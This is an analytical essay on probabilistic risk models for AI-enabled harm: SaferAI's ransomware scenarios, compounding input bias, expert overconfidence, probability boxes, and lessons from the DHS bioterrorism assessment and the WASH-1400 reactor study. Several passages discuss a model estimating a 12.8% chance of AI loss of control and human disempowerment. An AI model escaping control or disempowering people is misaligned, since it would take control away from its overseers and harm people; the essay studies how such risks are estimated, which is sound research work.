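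The ransomware model shows how a risk threshold could work. If its sampled losses are roughly lognormal, the chance that the expected loss exceeds $1 billion a year is about 10% with late-2025 AI and 19% with top-scoring AI. A regulator who tolerated a 15% chance would accept late-2025 AI but reject top-scoring AI.

But some of that 10% would exist without AI, because nobody knows how many ransomware groups there are. A threshold on the total could block a harmless model, and better data on these groups could then make the same model acceptable. A threshold on the increase in risk would avoid most of these problems.

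Safeguards can limit attackers' access to the AI. Murray and colleagues assume full access in their models, but suggest adding a factor for the probability that attackers get it. This factor should multiply only the loss that AI adds, since attackers without access can still attack without AI. If 40% of the ransomware activity had access, the loss would be roughly the $104 million expected without AI plus 40% of the $154 million that AI adds, or $166 million. Multiplying the whole $258 million by 40% would give $103 million, about the same as if AI had no effect.

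The SaferAI models compare the risk when attackers have AI of a certain capability with the risk when AI doesn't help them. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to consider what attackers can already use. If a competitor's model is just as good, releasing another may add very little risk. But if every developer reasons this way, each release can look safe while the total risk keeps rising. A regulator could set a limit on total risk for the whole industry, but would then have to decide how to divide it among developers.

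### Why the results can't be ranked

Ranking these results by size is not a sound way to decide what to work on first, even among the nine SaferAI scenarios, because their dollar totals depend on how narrowly the team defined them. The small-firm ransomware model covers only the 10 groups that break in through software flaws. Including groups that use other methods would raise the count to 32 and, if nothing else changed, more than triple the expected loss. Neither definition is wrong, but the scenario would rank much higher under the broader one.

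Ratios avoid this problem because the uplift can be the same whether a scenario is broad or narrow. But they don't measure the size of the harm. If AI triples an annual loss of $1 million, it adds $2 million a year, while a 10% increase in an annual loss of $1 billion adds $100 million.

Comparing ransomware with loss of control is even harder, because the ransomware result is an expected loss per year and the loss-of-control result is a probability over 44 years. Spread evenly over that period, a 12.8% chance is about 0.3% a year. At that rate, loss of control would have the same expected annual cost as the ransomware scenario with late-2025 AI if losing control cost about $83 billion. Almost anyone would put the cost of permanent human disempowerment far higher, so loss of control would have a much higher expected cost, even at the lowest probability its model allows.

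A ranking by total risk isn't a good reason to move money between ransomware and loss of control. The comparison relies on a price that neither model contains, and it treats the 12.8% estimate for loss of control as if it had the same kind of support as the ransomware figures. The ransomware baseline at least starts from real attacks, and someone can check parts of it against actual payments, but the loss-of-control estimate has no comparable record. A funding decision should also depend on how much risk the money would remove, which the ranking doesn't show.

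## What weak inputs do to the result

Suppose an attack has ten steps, each of which succeeds 40% of the time among attackers who get that far. Experts who overrate AI estimate 60% for every step, with a 90% interval from 34% to 83% that includes the true value. The true success rate for the whole attack is about one in 9,500, but the simulated mean is 0.6%, or about one in 165. The typical sampling error is about 3% of that mean with 1,000 draws and about 0.3% with 100,000. Both estimates are about 58 times too high, and extra draws can't fix this because they only bring the result closer to what the inputs imply.

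### Errors in the same direction

If an analyst overstates each of n factors by a factor of b, the product is too high by a factor of bⁿ. Here that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This error is not visible in the spread of the results. With independent draws, the 90% interval for the whole attack runs from about 0.1% to 1.7%, and fewer than one draw in a thousand is as low as the true probability, because such a draw would need low values for nearly all ten steps at once.

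Using the same percentile for all ten steps in each draw, as if a single source of uncertainty affected them all, would widen the interval to roughly 0.002%–16%. That range includes the true value, but its centre is still far too high.

To find the bias, the analyst has to compare the product with something that people have counted. If criminals make 2,000 attempts a year, the model predicts 12 successes a year, when the true rate is about one every five years. Even if only one victim in ten reports an attack, the model implies about six reports in five years, and the chance of getting none would be about 0.2% if the model were right. The analyst can therefore detect a 58-fold error with a crude count, but can't tell from it which step is wrong, and so may have to scale down the whole product without changing the individual steps.

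A model can get the total right even when its inputs are wrong. If it has three times the true number of attackers and a third of the true success rate, it still gives the correct number of successes. But if the true rate is 60% and the model uses 20%, AI could multiply the rate by up to 5 in the model, and by at most about 1.7 in reality.

There is no total yet to compare the estimated effect of AI with. If a model multiplies ten factors and overstates AI's effect on each by 10%, it overstates the total uplift by a factor of 2.6. That error is about as large as the whole increase that the ransomware model's central values imply for late-2025 AI.

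Reviewers may also miss a shared bias. Murray and colleagues worry that experts who see a finished baseline will adjust their views towards it. They suggest having several experts build separate models and then reconcile them. This would cost more but would show how much the experts disagree before they see each other's numbers.

### A tail that somebody guessed

In the five-factor worked example, the damage per success has a median of $1 million and a 90% interval from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. An expert could just as easily have said thirty times instead of ten.

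| 90% interval for damage | Median loss | Mean loss | Chance of more than $50m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1m to $10m | $9m | $46m | 17% |
| $0.03m to $30m | $9m | $145m | 23% |

The mean more than triples, while the median hardly changes. About half of the new mean comes from the top 1% of draws, which represent losses the expert has probably never seen.

A bounded distribution has the opposite problem, because it rules out any damage above its maximum. The most right-skewed standard PERT distribution with a minimum of zero and a 95th percentile of $10 million has a maximum of about $22 million. Under the lognormal in the first row of the table, damage has only a 1.3% chance of exceeding $22 million, but those outcomes contribute 21% of the mean. The SaferAI models also cap damage, and the experts may never have considered those caps.

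Murray and colleagues think experts find it hard to allow for rare catastrophes when they estimate an average and a range, and would model those catastrophes separately. An analyst could estimate how often a successful attack spreads far beyond its first victim, and how much it then costs. The worked example has about 17 successful attacks a year. If one in 10,000 spreads this way and costs $5 billion, the expected annual loss rises by $9 million. If one in 1,000 does, it rises by $86 million. The result still depends on a guess, but readers can see the guess and compare it with past outbreaks.

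### Experts who are too sure

The ranges people give for uncertain quantities are usually too narrow. In experiments that began in the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of various quantities. The true values should have fallen outside the ranges 2% of the time, but they did so between a third and almost half of the time, depending on the group. After the students saw their results, their ranges still missed the true values about a fifth of the time.

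Weather forecasters are much better calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They find out the next day whether they were right, whereas experts on AI-assisted ransomware get almost no such feedback.

Overconfidence about damage can make the mean loss too low as well as the published interval too narrow. Suppose the $0.1–10 million range in the worked example has a 70% chance of containing the true value, not 90%. Widening the lognormal to match raises the mean loss from $46 million to about $200 million. If the range has only a 50% chance, the same correction gives $5.8 billion. Hardly anyone would believe that figure, which mostly reflects implausibly large losses in the lognormal's tail. An analyst correcting for overconfidence therefore has to ask about the tail as well as widen the range.

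Performance weighting gives more influence to experts whose ranges have proved reliable. In the version the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, experts also answer seed questions, to which only the analyst knows the answers. Suppose two experts each give 90% intervals for ten such questions. The first expert's intervals contain the true value nine times, and the second's only four times. A well-calibrated expert would do as badly as the second only about once in 7,000 tries, so the second gets almost no weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise score well by giving very wide ones.

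Abigail Colson and Cooke later examined 33 studies that had used this method. Most of the experts did badly on calibration, even when answering questions in their own fields. Weighted combinations of their answers usually did better than simple averages, but the advantage was smaller on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. Researchers have disputed how large it is.

An elicitation about AI could use seed questions on last year's ransomware figures or on trials whose results are not yet public. The biology trial described earlier would have made a good seed question, since forecasters expected AI to more than double a success rate that didn't rise. Language models can easily answer hundreds of seed questions, but they may have seen the answers in training. A good score on questions about the present is also limited evidence of good judgment about an AI that doesn't exist yet.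 Touzet and colleagues list scalable, calibrated expert judgment among the field's unsolved technical problems.

### Ignorance entered as a distribution

If an expert says only that a probability lies between 10% and 50%, using a uniform distribution adds the assumption that every value in that range is equally likely. A probability box, or p-box, avoids this assumption. It consists of two curves, which give the lowest and highest probability that a quantity is below each value, and it allows any distribution between them.

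Suppose an expert is willing to make only these statements about the average damage per success: it is between zero and $100 million, it is as likely to be below $1 million as above, and there is a 95% chance that it is below $10 million. The two extreme distributions that fit are:

| Share of the probability | Lowest damage allowed | Highest damage allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $1m |
| 45% | $1m | $10m |
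| 5% | $10m | $100m |
| Mean | $0.95m | $10m |

Suppose also that there are between 10 and 30 successful attacks a year. The mean annual loss is then between $9.5 million (10 × $0.95 million) and $300 million (30 × $10 million). With 10 attacks, the loss exceeds $50 million only if the damage per attack exceeds $5 million, which has a probability of at least 5%. With 30 attacks, damage of $1.7 million per attack is enough, and the probability of exceeding $50 million could be as high as 50%. These limits hold no matter how the number of attacks and the damage per attack depend on each other.

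A Monte Carlo analyst might enter a uniform distribution for the attacks and the usual lognormal for the damage. That gives mean damage of $53 million and a 25% chance that damage exceeds $50 million. Both figures are reasonable, but the expert's statements fit many others equally well. A regulator who tolerates at most a 10% chance of exceeding $50 million couldn't tell from those statements whether the scenario meets that limit.

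The mean depends heavily on the $100 million maximum. If the expert can't name a maximum, the mean has no upper limit, but the chance of exceeding $50 million is still between 5% and 50%. P-boxes get very wide when a model multiplies ten uncertain factors, and they don't distinguish sensible distributions from extreme ones that nobody believes. They also don't correct overconfidence, because the box is wrong if the expert's 95% is wrong. They are most useful for testing whether a decision would be the same everywhere in the box, in which case the analyst doesn't need better inputs to make it.

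### The bioterrorism assessment

Wider ranges and probability boxes don't help much when attackers react to the analysis itself. This was the main issue in a dispute over a bioterrorism model from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS completed its first assessment in January 2006 and asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review it.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) bioterrorism risk assessment covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree with 17 stages, from the terrorists' first decisions to the detection of an attack. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 review, explains the calculation. For each agent, DHS drew 500 sets of probabilities from distributions based on expert opinion, then ranked the agents by expected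 deaths. The largest tree had 192,928 scenarios. The publisher's summary of the full review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, mentions "models with fidelity far exceeding existing data".

The event tree in the DHS model treated terrorists' choices as random events and took their probabilities from experts. The National Research Council argued that for such complex decisions these probabilities should be outputs of the analysis, because a terrorist chooses after seeing the defences. Even if scientists had completely changed their view of an agent's effects, the model's probability of an attack with that agent would have stayed the same.

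DHS (2008) replied that intelligence analysts had considered the terrorists' aims and the likely consequences when they gave their probabilities. It also objected to the reviewers' alternative, in which the terrorist picks the most harmful option, because terrorists don't know which option that is and the government's own models can't always predict it. A realistic version would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which nobody has.

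Gerald Brown, a member of the review committee, continued the argument with Louis Anthony Cox. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can mislead a defender, because the attacker may act on information that the experts don't have. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. The attacker picks whichever looks more likely to work, perhaps after some research. Their figures imply these expected deaths:

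| What the attacker can learn first | Protect B only | Protect both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(The last row assumes that the attacker picks A if both would work.) An event tree based on what the defender knows predicts attack B, which supports protecting only B. That is right if the attacker learns nothing more. Otherwise the attacker will sometimes find out that B would fail and switch to A, which is unprotected.

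Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. Here that means protecting both, which would result in 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker learns nothing. This method doesn't require the defender to know what the attacker thinks, which answers part of DHS's objection. In a separate response, Brown and Cox warn that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge "may be worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

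This objection is weaker for ransomware than for a single terrorist attack. Criminals make many attempts every year, so analysts can measure what they usually do, at least until AI changes it. The objection is stronger for the SaferAI models of espionage and sabotage, in which a few capable attackers can study a target before they choose it. Adding the missing feedback between attackers and defenders would help only if the analyst also knew what each side could observe.

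The review also found a plain mistake in how the tree counted repeated attacks, each of which succeeds with some probability. If that probability is 0.9, then once one attack succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks, including that one, is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The formula in the DHS report gave 1.25, and a later correction gave 91. DHS admitted the error but said it did not affect the published results, because DHS had divided every agent's risk by the total risk, which cancelled the error out.

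The National Research Council pointed out that, because of that division, no published result would change if better detection cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third. The division also kept outsiders from reproducing the results or checking them against anything. DHS answered that White House staff had wanted relative risks and that removing the division would be simple. The rankings were useful for choosing between agents, but they couldn't show whether the whole problem deserved more money or less.

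The two sides also disagreed about whether to use distributions in the tree. The Council showed that the overall distribution of deaths depends only on the mean of each branch's probability, and recommended asking experts for single probabilities. (Along a whole path, that result holds only if the unknowns at different stages are independent.) DHS replied that single probabilities would have produced a tidy ranking from 1 to 28, which decision-makers would have taken as sound. The Council's mathematics is right for the overall distribution, but DHS had a good reason to show how much the answer could change with better knowledge.

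In a draft of the review, the committee recommended that nobody use the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected the assessment's deficiencies. DHS objected that the committee had called the method adequate but incomplete in its interim report. DHS also said that a simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This agreement is some reassurance about the ranking, but two methods can agree because they rest on the same assumptions about terrorists. After the final review, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later versions.

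### What happened to WASH-1400

A similar dispute had surrounded the reactor safety study WASH-1400 three decades earlier. Before the work began, one technical adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study appeared in 1975 and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared the danger to the public from a hundred reactors with that from meteorites.

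In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group approved of fault trees and event trees as a method, but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't say whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. It also called the executive summary a poor description of the study. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It kept the method for narrower uses.

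Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks, minor faults and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that designers had concentrated on. It had not predicted this accident, and neither of the two plants it analysed had the same design. But someone who had used the study to decide which kinds of failure to examine would have chosen roughly the right ones.

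The Three Mile Island accident suggested that the estimated total rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years was too low. American power reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied only about a 2% chance of at least one melt. A single accident is weak evidence about a rate, but later experience points the same way. By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years and five cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, five times the estimated rate. The five melts aren't a clean test of the estimate, because Chernobyl's design was very different from the American ones and a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. The tsunami is also an example of a common cause that defeats several safety systems at once.

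The US regulator returned to these methods after Three Mile Island and now uses them routinely, but it doesn't rely on the probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements that apply regardless of the estimated probability. The researchers want the same combination for AI, but note that developers can't yet give firm guarantees about systems whose inner workings they don't understand.

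Nuclear engineers could gradually replace their early guesses with data from many plants, because the same types of pump and valve ran for decades. AI modellers lack this advantage. The SaferAI team's Cybench benchmark score, for example, was out of date within months.

### Numbers that people can check, or only quote

Murray and colleagues argue that detailed numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. They point out that developers' usual thresholds don't show how much a safeguard reduces the risk. The bioterrorism dispute partly supports them, since the reviewers could find the faulty formula only because DHS had written it down. They couldn't have found a similar mistake in a statement that the risk is "significant". The inconsistent success rates in the SaferAI ransomware model are visible for the same reason.

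Many more people see the headline number than read the inputs. The summary of WASH-1400 compared the risk of reactor accidents with that of meteorites for the public, but left out the doubts in the technical volumes. The DHS assessment was classified, and DHS complained that the outside scientists who checked the Council's review had no access to the original. A precise figure can also misdirect criticism. Experts may spend a meeting arguing over whether a step succeeds 60% or 70% of the time while the model omits a whole route to harm, which has no number for them to correct.

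The case for explicit numbers depends on whether anyone can check them, which requires published inputs, people with time to review them, and a record of what happened. The June 2026 preprint on losing control of AI lists its inputs, so reviewers can find errors in its reasoning. But there is no record of outcomes to compare its estimate with, so nobody can show that 12.8% is closer to the truth than 1% or 50%.

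A developer who releases a model has judged its risk acceptable, even if nobody estimated that risk. A weak estimate with its inputs attached is better than an unexplained decision. But it is worse than no estimate when someone treats it as a measurement, for example by approving a model because its estimated loss is 5% below a limit.

### Tests against real losses

Nobody has shown that a model of this kind predicts losses from AI-enabled attacks. Most of SaferAI's checks compare opinions with other opinions. Its check against total ransom payments uses outside data but doesn't test the effect of AI. SaferAI says it has not yet validated the models against incident data but plans to.

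The wide intervals make the totals hard to refute. For small-firm ransomware with late-2025 AI, the model's 90% interval runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, so almost any plausible loss would fit. Changes over time are a better test. The central values imply about 128 successful attacks a year without AI and 284 with late-2025 AI. If 10% of victims report attacks in each period, reports should rise from about 13 to 28 a year, an increase that would rarely happen by chance. The analyst doesn't need to know the reporting rate, as long as it stays the same.

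Factors such as police operations, better defences or a shift to theft without encryption also change the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues note that ransom payments and costs can vary wildly from year to year. A better test would compare scenarios. The models predict the largest relative rise in invoice fraud by amateurs and a fall in ransomware against large firms. If, as AI spread, losses from both rose by the same proportion, that would be evidence against the models' ranking of scenarios, even if nobody knew the true totals.

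The records would have to match the scenarios. For the ransomware model, each report would need to give the victim's size, how the attackers got in, whether they both stole and encrypted data, whether the victim paid and what recovery cost. Investigators would also have to judge how capable the group was and whether it used AI, which they often can't tell. Insurance claims contain much of the cost information, but insured firms may have better defences than uninsured ones. If investigators also recorded failed attempts and how far each intruder got, analysts could test the success rates of individual steps, although they would still miss attempts that nobody noticed.

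Average damage per attack takes longer to estimate than the number of attacks. If the standard deviation of the damage per attack is three times its mean, estimating the mean to within about 20% takes 225 attacks, and estimating it to within about 10% takes 900. Even samples of that size could miss the rare disasters that contribute most to the mean.

Analysts could also score the intervals against actual losses. If SaferAI published a forecast of next year's losses for each of its nine scenarios, about eight of the nine 90% intervals should contain the actual figure. If the errors were independent and the intervals well calibrated, the chance that five or fewer would do so would be under 1%. But the intervals for scenarios that rely on the same language model could all miss together. SaferAI would also need to freeze each version of its models before the results came in, because a model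 adjusted after every miss could never fail the test. Murray and colleagues expect to revise and replace the models often as crime changes.

Direct experiments could replace expert opinion for some inputs, such as how much AI helps volunteers or professional testers break into a practice network. But as Murray and colleagues point out, researchers can't run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers and a real espionage target. Nor can they test an AI that nobody has built. Attacks that have never happened are even harder to quantify, because their baseline is zero, so there is nothing for the model to multiply, and there would be no loss data until one occurred.
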